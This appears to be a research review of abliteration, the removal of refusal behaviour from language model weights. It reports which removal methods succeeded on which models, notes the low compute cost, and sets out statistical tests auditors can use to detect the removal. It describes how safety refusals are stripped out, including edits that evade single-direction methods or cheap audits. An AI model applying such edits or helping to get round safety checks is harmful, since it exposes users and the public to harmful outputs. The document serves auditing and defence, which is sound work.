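*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* tested whether refusal is becoming harder to remove by comparing an older and a newer model from each of four families (Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral Small), plus a smaller Qwen pair. The main models had 22 to 32 billion parameters, and the newer model in each pair came out 9 to 23 months after the older one.

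The study applied the same procedure to every model. Three methods delete one or more estimated directions. Another, which the study calls optimisation-based, adjusts the weights without estimating a direction, until the model's internal outputs on harmful prompts resemble those on harmless ones. For each method, an automated search tried 100 versions of the edit. Among the versions that changed the model's first-word probabilities on harmless prompts by no more than a fixed amount, the study kept the one that left the fewest refusals. An automatic judge then labelled the answers to 972 harmful prompts that the search had not used.

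The table gives the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points. A positive number means the newer model refused more.

| Family | Before any edit | After direction-based removal (average of three methods) | After optimisation-based removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |

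There is no uniform trend. The direction-based methods were much less effective on the newer OLMo model than on its predecessor, but the newer model was no harder to edit by optimisation. The newer Qwen model kept more refusals under both approaches, though it also refused more to begin with. The newer Mistral Small model initially refused far more than the older one, but this difference disappeared after either kind of removal.

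These differences are uncertain because the study ran the search only once for each main model and method. When it repeated the searches on the small Qwen pair with different random choices, the refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 points, and by as much as 25.2. The differences also depended on the prompts. After direction-based removal, the newer Gemma model's refusal rate was 49.3 points higher than its predecessor's on a set of requests for malicious code, but 6.8 points lower on the public collections.

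Gemma-4-31B, the newest Gemma model, refused 89.3% of the harmful prompts before any edit and 90.1% after the standard method of deleting a difference of averages. The other two direction-based methods reduced the refusal rate to 67.8% and 40.4%, and the optimisation-based method reduced it to 0.6%. Someone who had tried only the standard method would have wrongly reported that the model's refusals withstood removal.

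A failed removal therefore shows only that one method didn't work with a given amount of effort, and more effort may well succeed. The study also tested edited models that other people had published. One version of the newer Qwen model refused 1.4% of the prompts, compared with 14.0% for the study's own best attempt, and one version of the newer OLMo model refused 0.7%, compared with 10.8%. Neither had lost much general ability.

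A model may also resist an edit because of an ordinary design choice that its developers made for other reasons, rather than because of how it represents refusal. The Gemma and OLMo models rescale each component's output before adding it to the residual stream, which restores part of a deleted direction. Correcting one of the methods for this reduced refusals further in all four models, by 3.1 to 19.9 points. The correction didn't remove the large difference between the two OLMo models, so rescaling doesn't explain all of the resistance.

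### Models that reason before they answer

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An ordinary chat model has to start refusing or complying from its first word, whereas a reasoning model could decide which to do anywhere in its chain of thought. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) studied this in four open-weight models.

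Researchers collected 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, had each model write five chains of thought per prompt, and then drew five answers from each chain. A judge scored every answer from 0, for a refusal, to 1, for detailed compliance. In all four models, answers to the same prompt varied much less when they shared a chain of thought than when they didn't, so the written reasoning, and not just the prompt, influences whether the model refuses. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the standard deviation of scores for answers from the same chain averaged only 0.003.

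The first sentence of a model's reasoning is sometimes enough to change its response. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which learned to reason by imitating text from a larger model, for help with identity theft and supplied the opening of its reasoning. Its average score over 15 attempts was 0.00 when the opening described someone asking how to commit the crime, and 0.98 when the opening had the model itself trying to work out how someone might do so. A second model that had imitated the same larger model scored 0.13 and 1.00, respectively.

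GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason about safety rules, settled on an outcome more gradually. The researchers traced these patterns only on prompts where the outcome depended heavily on the chain of thought, so the patterns may not hold for other harmful requests.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then tried directional ablation. Since refusal could form before or during the reasoning, they computed one direction from the end of the prompt and another from the activations averaged over the whole chain of thought. Ablation increased harmful compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered the models' scores on reasoning tests by 5% to 30%, while Arditi and colleagues had found an average loss of less than 1% on general tests.

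These losses aren't exactly comparable. Reasoning tests require long chains of steps, so a small disturbance at each step could add up to a large loss even if refusal were just as concentrated. The researchers also scored unfinished answers as 0, which may make ablation look less effective than it was. Still, the results give some reason to think that one direction captures refusal less completely in these models.

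Reasoning settings also limit what the studies of newer models can show. The four-family comparison switched reasoning off, and Shi and colleagues ran GLM-5.3-Flash at its low reasoning setting. Neither study measured how much refusal would remain if the edited models reasoned at length, as they may when customers use them.

### Training that spreads refusal out

If concentration makes refusal easy to remove, developers could try to train models whose refusals are less concentrated. Typical refusals are short and formulaic, and Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* that this leaves one strong, uniform signal that is easy to find.

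The researchers used GPT-4o to help write longer refusals for 4,289 harmful prompts. Each refusal begins with a neutral overview of the topic, then refuses, then gives an ethical reason. They trained three small chat models on these refusals mixed with 5,711 ordinary questions and answers. They then abliterated each model, choosing the direction that reduced its refusals most while keeping at least 70% of its answers coherent. The table shows the share of 550 harmful questions that the models refused.

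| Model | Ordinary version, before and after abliteration | Extended-refusal version, before and after abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100.0% → 20.7% | 100.0% → 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100.0% → 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100.0% → 96.7% |

The protection did little harm to the models' normal performance. The extra training lowered their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 0.6 to 1.3 points, though it also made them somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

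The gains are large but may be overstated, because the judge classified answers as safe or unsafe, so a harmless but useless answer could count as a refusal. This matters most for Llama-2, where 10.9% of the extended-refusal model's answers were incoherent after abliteration. The models also had at most 7 billion parameters, and the attack removed only one direction. Gemma-4-31B also withstood that kind of attack, but a different attack removed nearly all its refusals.

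It's also unclear whether the training works by spreading refusal out. Abu Shairah and colleagues argue that it preserves the distance between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. In Llama-2, abliteration reduced this distance by 28.7 units in the ordinary model and by 13.7 in the extended-refusal one. But the ordinary model started with a much larger distance, and its distance was still larger afterwards (83.3 against 61.0). If distance alone explained refusal, the ordinary model should have refused more after abliteration, but it refused far less.

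A simpler possibility is that the trained models refuse later in their responses. Because they open with an overview, the decision to refuse may depend less on the activations at the end of the prompt, where researchers usually look for the refusal direction. However, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites a study of a small OLMo model in which more varied refusal openings did spread refusal-related activity over more dimensions and made removing a single direction less effective.

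In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of concentration, in which refusal depends on a small number of attention heads. These components carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and Llama-3 8B has 1,024 of them. The researchers scored each head by how strongly its output aligned with the refusal direction, then switched off the highest-scoring heads. With 50 heads off, Llama-3 answered a harmful request it had previously refused. In Llama-2, several heads ranked near the top for every one of the 50 prompts tested.

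To remedy this, Huang and colleagues switch off a random selection of heads at each step of safety training. The model can't rely on any particular head, so it has to learn to refuse through many of them. They scale up the remaining heads to keep the total output about the same on average, and leave all the heads on in normal use. They report that models trained this way were more robust to having heads switched off, resisted several jailbreaks considerably better, and remained about as useful.

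However, even if refusal is spread across a thousand heads, they could all write along the same direction r, and deleting r would then remove refusal from all of their outputs. A model could therefore keep refusing with many heads switched off and still be easy to abliterate. Switching off heads can also cause confusion that looks like refusal. With 200 heads off, an older Qwen model began 46% of its answers by apologising that it didn't understand the question, which probably reflected confusion.

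Training against removal may also move refusal instead of spreading it. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* discusses one 7B model in which adversarial safety training shifted refusal to an earlier layer but left it in a few dimensions. An attacker who looked only in the usual layer might fail, but the model would be no less vulnerable to one who searched every layer. Claims that such training works therefore need tests against several kinds of removal, including methods that don't depend on finding a direction.

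### What concentration means for an auditor

Concentration affects how easily someone can remove refusal. In the four-family comparison, the direction-based methods took a median of 18 minutes to search through 100 versions of an edit on one high-end graphics processor, and the optimisation-based method took 81 minutes. If an auditor knows that a model's refusals depend on one direction, they have reason to expect that people will remove them, including many people with little money or expertise.

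How concentrated refusal is and how visible its removal is are separate questions. Suppose two models each refuse 95% of a set of harmful prompts, one through a single direction and the other through fifty. If someone reduces both rates to 2%, an auditor who sends those prompts will see the same fall in both, even though the second edit may have taken far more work.

How concentrated refusal is may indirectly affect whether audits can detect its removal, because an edit that has to disturb more of the model could also change more of its ordinary answers. When Abu Shairah and colleagues abliterated three extended-refusal models, two lost around 5 points on MMLU, while no ordinary model lost more than 1.6. But those edits failed to remove most refusals, so they don't show how a successful removal would have affected the same models.

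## How many harmful prompts does it take to notice that refusal is gone?

About 20 prompts are enough if an edit has removed refusal across all topics and the auditor knows how often the model normally refuses. The number can rise to hundreds when the edit leaves many refusals in place. If nobody knows the model's normal refusal rate, sending more prompts doesn't help, because the auditor has nothing to compare the result with.

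### A test with 20 prompts

Suppose a model normally refuses 95% of a large pool of harmful prompts. An auditor draws 20 prompts at random from the pool, sends them to the served model, and flags the model if it refuses fewer than 15.

If the served model refuses a share p of the pool, the probability that it refuses exactly k of the 20 prompts is

P(k) = C(20, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of 20. Adding up P(k) for k from 0 to 14 gives the probability that the auditor flags the model. The table shows the result for several refusal rates.

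| Share of the pool that the served model refuses | Probability that the auditor flags it |
|---|---|
| 95% (unaltered) | 0.03% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | over 99.99% |

Suppose an auditor sends 20 harmful prompts and flags any model that refuses fewer than 15. An unaltered model that refuses 95% of such prompts will be wrongly flagged about 3 times in 10,000, and a model whose refusal rate has fallen to 10% will pass about once in 100 billion audits. Five prompts are enough to detect a drop this large. If the auditor flags any model that refuses fewer than three of the five, the audit will catch the altered model 99% of the time and wrongly flag the unaltered one about once in 900 audits.

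Smaller drops in the refusal rate take more prompts to detect. For a false positive rate of 5% and a 90% chance of detection, the auditor needs roughly 70 prompts to notice a fall from 95% to 85%, and roughly 220 to notice a fall from 95% to 90%.

The abliterated models that people publish tend to be easy to detect. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* tested eight of them on 972 harmful prompts, and they refused 6.4% on average, according to WildGuard, a classifier that recognises refusals. Some of the study's own edits removed much less of the refusal behaviour. One edited version of Qwen3.8-27B still refused 74.3% of the prompts, and a model with that refusal rate would pass the 20-prompt test 59% of the time.

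The calculation assumes that the auditor labels every answer correctly and draws the prompts at random from the pool on which the model's normal refusal rate was 95%. Sending one prompt 20 times would be much less informative, because a model's answers to the same prompt tend to agree. Twenty prompts on one topic would miss a removal confined to another topic.

The test takes little compute or reading time. If each answer stops at 512 tokens, the served model produces at most about 10,000 tokens in total, and one person can read all the answers in about half an hour.

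### Repeating the test without adding false alarms

A provider can change a model at any time, so a regulator or customer may want to keep checking, but each repeated test adds to the risk of a false alarm. An auditor who runs the 20-prompt test on an unchanged model every day, with fresh prompts, has an 11% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. With hourly tests, the chance is 94%.

Many monitoring systems have a much higher error rate per check. *Who Drifted* (2026) examined a common setup in which a model scores each answer from a deployed system and staff receive an alert when the average score falls. The software repeated an ordinary significance test at every step and raised false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

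Richter and colleagues avoid this problem with a test that treats evidence as the winnings of a gambler who bets that the two models differ. The test has four steps:

1. The auditor sends the same prompt to the reference model and the served model, and gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. For refusal, the score could be 1 if the model refused and 0 if it didn't.
2. A small neural network converts each score s into a number φ(s) between −0.5 and 0.5. This is the bet. The network learns from earlier pairs of answers to give higher numbers to scores that are more typical of the reference model.
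3. The auditor's wealth starts at 1. After each pair, the auditor multiplies it by 1 + φ(b) − φ(b′), where b is the reference model's score and b′ is the served model's.
4. If the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the highest false positive rate the auditor will accept, the auditor stops and reports a change. For α = 5%, the threshold is 20. Otherwise, the network also learns from the new pair and the auditor continues.

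Suppose the network assigns φ(1) = 0.4 to a refusal and φ(0) = −0.4 to any other answer. The wealth stays the same when both models refuse or neither does. It is multiplied by 1 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.8 when only the reference model refuses, and by 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2 when only the served model refuses.

If the reference model refuses 95% of prompts and the served model refuses 10%, only the reference model refuses in about 86% of pairs, and only the served model refuses in 0.5%. Multiplying the wealth by 1.8 six times raises it from 1 to 34, so the test usually stops after about seven pairs. If the served model still refuses 85% of prompts, the test takes around 100 pairs, even with the best possible bet. The real test needs more pairs in both cases because the network has to learn how to bet.

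### Why the guarantee holds whenever the auditor stops

If the served model is unchanged, the two kinds of disagreement are equally likely. In the example, one multiplies the auditor's wealth by 1.8 and the other by 0.2. These average to 1, so the auditor's expected wealth stays the same. This holds for any bet the network outputs, as long as it outputs the bet before it receives the scores.

If nothing has changed, the auditor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching a wealth of 20, a result known as Ville's inequality. If the chance were higher, the auditor could plan to stop at 20, and the expected wealth would be more than 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible in a fair game that starts with a wealth of 1.

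The certificates in He and colleagues' ablation experiments are based on the same principle, so here too the auditor can check the result after every prompt and stop at any time.

An auditor may not want an alarm for every small change. A provider might have adjusted the temperature, for instance, which slightly alters the answers. Richter and colleagues therefore add a tolerance, ε, and divide every multiplier by exp(ε). They define the distance between two models as the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network could achieve. If the distance is no more than ε, the average multiplier is at most

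(1 + ε) / exp(ε) ≤ 1

so the auditor doesn't expect to gain. The wealth tends to grow only when the models differ by more than the tolerance.

In the example, where φ is either 0.4 or −0.4, a difference of 5 percentage points in refusal rate is a distance of 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. To ignore differences of that size, an auditor would divide each multiplier by exp(0.04), or about 1.04. Larger changes would then take somewhat longer to detect.

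### What the experiments found

Richter and colleagues tried the method on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. They removed the safety training by fine-tuning each model on 50,000 instructions paired with unsafe answers, and saved ten checkpoints of each, some much closer to the original than others. An automatic scoring service rated how toxic each model's text was.

The test compared each checkpoint with its original in 48 runs, using up to 2,000 prompts per run and a 5% limit on false positives. It detected even the Llama 3 checkpoints closest to the original in almost 80% of runs. Detecting checkpoints further from the original took fewer prompts, often only hundreds. Results for Gemma and Mistral were similar.

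To measure false positives, the researchers compared each original model with itself, using different random choices to generate the text. The false positive rate stayed below 5% for all three models, but each comparison was repeated only 24 times, so this means at most one false alarm per model. Repeating a standard statistical test after every batch gave a rate of 8.3% for two of the models, which is only two false alarms in 24. The mathematical proof is a better reason to trust the guarantee than these small counts.

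Neither the edit nor the measured behaviour in these experiments matches abliteration, so the method's power to detect ablation is an inference.

The inference is strong if the auditor scores refusals directly. The test uses only the scores, so a fall in the refusal rate from 95% to 1% is the same evidence whether fine-tuning or ablation caused it. Arditi and colleagues found that deleting one direction had that effect on Llama-3 8B.

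The inference is much weaker if the auditor scores toxicity. Richter and colleagues also examined a version of Llama 3 tuned to refuse less. Its toxicity scores were closer to the original model's than were the scores of a version fine-tuned on a mixture of tasks that included describing code and detecting stereotypes. An auditor using toxicity scores would have concluded that the multi-task model had changed more, although nobody had set out to weaken its safety.

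Auditors could measure a test's power directly by running it on models with edits of known strength. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this for fine-tuning. The researchers trained two models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful from none to all, so they could state how strong a change their test could detect. They found that a single overall score would have missed the change, because the change was concentrated in particular aspects of the models' behaviour. An auditor looking for missing refusals should therefore score refusal separately instead of averaging it with other measures.

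### What counts as a refusal?

Researchers disagree about which answers are refusals. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) counts an answer as a refusal only if the model states that it can't, won't or isn't allowed to do what the user asked, even if it then provides what the user wanted. A warning or a change of subject doesn't count. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) focuses on whether the user receives anything useful, so it counts vague deflections as refusals, along with answers that stay on topic but leave out the harmful details.

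Two auditors could report different refusal rates for the same answers without either making a mistake. The difference could be large for an abliterated model, because its answers may contain warnings or harmless generalities without a clear refusal.

Liu, Li and Wu (2026) found this pattern after a different kind of edit. In *Perturbation Probing*, they identified 50 of the 350,208 neurons (individual computing units) in Qwen3-4B that strongly influenced its refusals. Switching these neurons off changed the form of the response on 80% of 520 harmful prompts. In 296 cases, a standard refusal became a warning that the request was illegal or unethical, followed by a discussion of the legal consequences. Only three responses contained harmful help, and all three included disclaimers.

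A keyword judge that searched only for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would count most refusals as gone, although the model still withheld nearly all the harmful content. Liu and colleagues themselves got a very different result in a smaller test of the same edit, where they generated only 60 tokens per answer. They found that the model now complied with 12 of the 14 prompts it had originally refused. The shorter answers or a looser definition of compliance may explain the difference.

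### How often do judges make mistakes?

Even with an agreed definition, automatic judges make errors. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* applied two judges to the same 40,824 answers from 42 edited models. Matching answers against a list of 33 phrases gave a refusal rate of 39.9%, while WildGuard gave 31.5%. The gap was wider for the eight models that other people had published, where the rates were 22.9% and 6.4%.

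The phrase list gave a higher rate mainly because it matched warnings and disclaimers late in long answers that WildGuard classified as compliance. Applying the list to only the first 100 tokens of each answer reduced the gap between the two averages to half a percentage point. The results for individual models still differed by 7.0 points on average, in both directions. Nobody labelled these answers by hand, so the comparison can't show which judge was right.

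Other studies have compared judges with human readers. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), WildGuard agreed with the human consensus on 96.3% of answers, and phrase matching agreed on 90.0%. Phrase matching did much worse in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), where it missed 41 of the 94 refusals among 200 answers from 32 models, mostly because the models had declined indirectly. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), phrase matching found only 36% of the refusals in a set of 50 answers. Its accuracy evidently depends on how the models word their refusals.

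Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of real refusals that it labels as refusals. Its specificity, q₀, is the share of other answers that it correctly labels as something else. If the true refusal rate is θ, the judge will on average report

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

The first term is the refusals that the judge recognises, and the second is the other answers that it mistakes for refusals.

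*Which Words a Model Fears* compared seven judges on 2,250 human-labelled answers, and the best had a sensitivity of 0.959 and a specificity of 0.942. This judge would measure a true refusal rate of 95% as 91.4%, and a true rate of 10% as 14.8%. The two rates are still easy to tell apart, but the judge's errors would make the 20-prompt test wrongly flag the unaltered model about 50 times in 10,000 instead of 3.

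An inaccurate judge can make the test unreliable. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, phrase matching detected refusals with a sensitivity of 0.564 and a specificity of 0.962. An auditor using a judge with those error rates would measure a true refusal rate of 95% as 54%, and would wrongly flag the unaltered model about 96% of the time.

Model judges can also mistake compliance for refusal, which can hide a removal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a human reader's labels for 89 answers with the verdicts two model judges had agreed on. The reader disagreed with the judges on eight, and seven of these were answers the judges had labelled as refusals and the reader as compliance.

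### Correcting for the judge

An auditor who knows the judge's error rates can rearrange the formula to estimate the true refusal rate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the better judge above, a reported rate of 14.8% gives (0.148 + 0.942 − 1) / 0.901, or about 10%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with the judge's error rates estimated from a sample of human-labelled answers. The correction is unreliable when the denominator is small, because dividing by it magnifies any error in the reported rate.

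Reusing the same error rates for another model is risky. As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out, it assumes that the judge makes the same errors on both models. That assumption is doubtful for edited models. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, agreement between the phrase list and WildGuard fell from 0.73 on the original models to 0.39 on the edited ones. (These figures are Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.)

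*Look Before You Steer* (2026) found a similar problem in a model with altered activations. Under the two strongest alterations, a keyword judge agreed with an independent judge on only 60% and 50% of answers, partly because the model had begun to repeat itself meaninglessly. An auditor therefore needs human labels for answers from both the served model and the original.

With a reference model, judge errors are less likely to cause false alarms. If the served model is unchanged, the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on both sets of answers, so the scores match on average. But errors can still make a real change harder to detect. When Richter and colleagues added random noise to their toxicity scores, the test needed more prompts but eventually detected the altered models just as often.

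This protection fails if the judge changes, for example because the auditor scored the reference answers a year earlier with an older version. *Who Drifted* proposes keeping a fixed set of human-labelled answers and regularly rescoring them with the current judge. Those answers never change, so a lasting change in the gap between the scores and the human labels must come from the judge.

In the simple case of broad removal, an auditor can avoid most of these problems by reading the 20 answers. Human readers aren't perfectly consistent either, and the two annotators in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* agreed on 90.5% of answers. But that level of disagreement would rarely make a model that refuses 10% of harmful prompts look like one that refuses 95%.

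### When nobody knows the normal refusal rate

A low refusal rate doesn't show that someone has removed a model's safety behaviour. The developer may have trained the model to refuse only the most dangerous requests, perhaps to reduce over-refusal, or may have done little safety training. SmolLM2 360M, one of the models that He and colleagues tested, refused 6.1% of harmful requests before any edit.

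Larger models also differ widely in how often they refuse. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, the ten unedited models refused between 55.7% and 89.9% of the same harmful prompts, as labelled by the same judge. The unedited Mistral-Small-2409 had the lowest rate, and refused fewer prompts than an edited version of Qwen3.8-27B, which still refused 74.3%.

No single threshold can classify both models correctly. The 20-prompt test would wrongly flag the unedited Mistral model about 94% of the time and miss the edited Qwen model more than half the time. Using more prompts wouldn't help, because any threshold low enough to pass the unedited Mistral model would also pass the edited Qwen model.

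A published refusal rate is a poor substitute for testing a reference model, because the rate depends on the prompts and the judge. Qwen2.5 7B refused 96% of the 100 harmful prompts used by Nakamura and 71.3% of the 572 used by He and colleagues. An auditor who took the first figure as normal and tested the model on the second set of prompts could mistake the difference for partial removal of refusal. The reference rate should be measured with the same prompts, judge and settings as the audit.

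A regulator could create a reference for a proprietary model by recording the model's answers when first approving it. Richter and colleagues describe this kind of audit, in which a regulator certifies a model and later checks it through an API.

An auditor might also compare the safety policies a model states with how it behaves. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) does this for four models, using harmful and harmless prompts. A large gap could be a sign of removal, because an edited model may still describe rules it no longer follows. The edited Llama-3 8B did something like this when it said it should reject harmful requests. But none of the four models in the study (GPT-4.1, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B) was abliterated, so the study can't show how much an edit widens the gap. An auditor would also need to know how large the gap normally is in unedited models.

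Without a reference, the auditor can still measure how often the served model refuses harmful prompts and compare that rate with a required minimum. This may be all a customer needs. For instance, a company choosing a model for a public chatbot has good reason to reject one that refuses only 10% of harmful prompts, whether someone removed its refusals or its developer never trained it to refuse.

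## Can answers to harmless prompts reveal the edit?

Answers to harmless prompts can probably reveal that a model has changed, but not that the change removed its refusals. Deleting the refusal direction also shifts some answers to harmless questions, and researchers have built inexpensive tests that detect very small changes in a model from harmless prompts alone. But the side effects differ from model to model, and routine updates trigger the same tests.

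Harmless prompts still have two advantages for an auditor. A provider's filters may intercept harmful requests but should let harmless ones through, and the auditor doesn't need a judge to decide which answers are refusals.

### Side effects on an unrelated task

People who abliterate a model usually want to remove its refusals and change nothing else. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested whether they succeed by giving original and abliterated models a task with nothing to refuse. Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It read a fixed set of analysts' briefs and a debate about one company, then predicted whether the share price would rise or fall. It also stated its confidence, chose a horizon of one, two or four weeks, and wrote a sentence arguing against its own prediction. Weekly share prices are close to unpredictable, so a consistent difference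 between two models reflects their inclinations rather than their skill.

The study used Google's Gemma-4-26B, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, and abliterated copies of both from the same publisher. Each model made five decisions per company per week for 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, so the four models made 21,600 decisions in all. None of the models refused. The table shows how the abliterated copies differed from the originals.

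| Measure | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bets on a rising price | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the argument against the decision | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of that argument | 3.68 → 2.73 | 3.46 → 1.29 |
| Share of decisions with a one-week horizon | −0.2 points | −42.0 points |

The rise in optimism is the best-supported result because Fafuła registered that prediction before collecting the data. In both families, the copy was more optimistic than the original in 16 of the 18 weeks. Most of the other rows are exploratory. For instance, Fafuła finalized the list of doubt words only after the run.

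Fafuła argues that the edit did not merely release opinions that refusals had suppressed. The original models never refused the task, and removing such suppression should have raised confidence in both families, but confidence fell slightly in Gemma. General damage to the models is also an unlikely explanation, since the abliterated Qwen followed the formatting instructions exactly as well as the original.

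Fafuła also looked for explanations other than the edit, and twice found one. The abliterated Gemma came with an outdated chat template, the file that turns a conversation into the text a model reads. This template garbled the system prompt by wrapping it in brackets and replacing line breaks with visible codes. Fafuła caught the error by checking the exact text sent to each model against the logged token counts, then discarded all of the abliterated Gemma's decisions and collected them again with the original template. In an earlier pilot, the two models being compared had been compressed with different tools. The pilot's results suggested that abliteration removes doubt, but in the uncompressed Gemma the share of decisions with confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%.

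A black-box auditor couldn't have run these checks. A provider that serves the abliterated Gemma as published might also serve its faulty template, and the auditor could then mistake a formatting error for an effect of the edit. The study also covers only one publisher, whose exact procedure isn't public, and one role, played in Polish. Other edits or tasks may produce different shifts.

### How easily could an auditor measure these shifts?

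With a reference model, an auditor can measure everything in the table from text alone, but some shifts take far more prompts to detect than missing refusals do. Suppose the original Gemma bets on a rise half the time. To detect an increase of 12.2 points with 90% probability and a 5% false positive rate, the auditor would need about 280 decisions from each model. Under the same assumptions, Qwen's 7.4-point increase would require about 770. The decisions must concern different companies or weeks, because a model asked the same question five times nearly always makes the same choice.

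Qwen's choice of horizon is much easier to measure. The original model chose a one-week horizon in about 95% of decisions, and the abliterated copy did so in about 55%. Suppose an auditor collects ten decisions and flags the model if fewer than eight have a one-week horizon. This test would catch the copy about 90% of the time and wrongly flag the original about 1% of the time. But it would almost never catch the abliterated Gemma, which chose one week nearly every time, as the original Gemma did.

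The auditor would therefore have to know in advance which habits an edit changes in a particular model. The auditor could find this out by abliterating a copy of an open-weight model, but couldn't do the same with a proprietary one.

Lower test scores may also be a sign of the edit. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that reasoning models typically lost 5% to 30% of their score, which would reduce a score of 80% to between 76% and 56%. An auditor who knows the original score exactly would need about 900 questions to detect a fall to 76% and about 30 to detect a fall to 56%. Ordinary chat models tend to lose much less, and detecting a fall from 80% to 79% would take about 14,000 questions.

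Over-refusal is more closely connected to the edit. Adding the refusal direction makes models refuse harmless requests, so deleting it should make them refuse fewer. But models seldom refuse ordinary harmless requests to begin with, as He and colleagues' tests showed. A model that normally refuses 2% of such requests has a 5% chance of answering 150 in a row, so an auditor would need about 150 answers without a refusal to conclude that the rate had fallen. Harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, should work better, because models are more likely to refuse them.

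Each of these shifts could have a cause other than abliteration. A developer may reduce over-refusal on purpose in an ordinary update, heavy quantization can lower test scores, and a new system prompt could make a model more optimistic. Fafuła compared the abliterated copies only with their originals, not with fine-tuned or quantized copies, so the study can't show which shifts are specific to abliteration.

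### Comparing two sets of answers

An auditor can test for any difference between the served model's answers and the reference model's, instead of looking for a particular side effect. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample problem, where the goal is to determine whether two sets of data could have come from the same source.

The auditor sends the same 25 prompts to both models and collects about ten answers per prompt from each. In the experiments, each prompt told the model to continue a short extract from Wikipedia, in one of five languages. To measure how similar two answers to a prompt are, the test counts the positions, out of 50, at which they have the same token. It then computes

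D = s(ref, ref) + s(served, served) − 2 × s(ref, served)

where s(ref, ref) is the average similarity of two answers from the reference model, s(served, served) is the same for the served model, and s(ref, served) is the average similarity of one answer from each. Suppose two answers from the same model match in 12 positions on average, and answers from different models match in 9. Then D = 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If the two models are identical, all three averages should be about equal and D should be close to 0. To see how large D can get by chance, the auditor compares the reference model with itself many times.

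The test detected quantized and watermarked versions of five models with a median power of 77.4%. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise text from its own models. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples of computer code. The test detected the change more than half the time after one training pass through the data, even though the Wikipedia prompts were unrelated to code.

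Fine-tuning a model for one purpose evidently changes its answers to unrelated prompts too. Directional ablation may change them less, because it removes a single direction, which researchers choose partly because removing it has little effect on harmless prompts. It still has some effect, since it slightly raised Llama-3 8B's prediction error.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints where nine companies served Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than $1. Eleven endpoints gave different answers from Meta's released weights, and some were further from Meta's version than a different model would have been. D measures the distance between two models, so a very large value may suggest a swap or a serious fault. A small value fits many explanations, including quantization, light fine-tuning and perhaps ablation.

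Other researchers have had less success with the test. When Cai and colleagues tried it on smaller quantized models, they detected the change less than 20% of the time, and usually at a rate close to the 5% expected by chance. Its average AUROC was only 0.670 on the altered models that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues created to compare such methods. A clean result from this test is therefore weak evidence that a model is unaltered.

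### Using token probabilities

A text answer shows only which token the model sampled, whereas token probabilities also show how likely the alternatives were. This makes the log-probability method described in the first section much more sensitive than Model Equality Testing, even though it uses only one token of output. Hourly checks with the log-probability method also cost about a thousandth as much.

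Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues report that the method can detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation. It also reliably detected the removal of one in every 1,024 weights, whereas Model Equality Testing did so only when they had removed about half of the weights.

All the methods were worse at detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains small low-rank additions to them. The researchers attribute this to the size of the change. In a small Qwen model, one step of ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as one step of LoRA. Ablation may therefore not be as hard to detect as LoRA, even though it is also a low-rank edit.

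Ablation makes a low-rank change to the weights, but not a tiny one. If a model has 4,096 values in its residual stream and the refusal direction is no more prominent in a weight matrix than a random direction, removing it takes away 1/4,096 of the matrix's squared length. The size of the change is therefore 1/64, or 1.6%, of the matrix's length. A single step of fine-tuning normally changes the weights by far less.

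The log-probability method uses the prompt "x". The edit should affect even a prompt this bland, because activations on harmless prompts usually have some component along the refusal direction.

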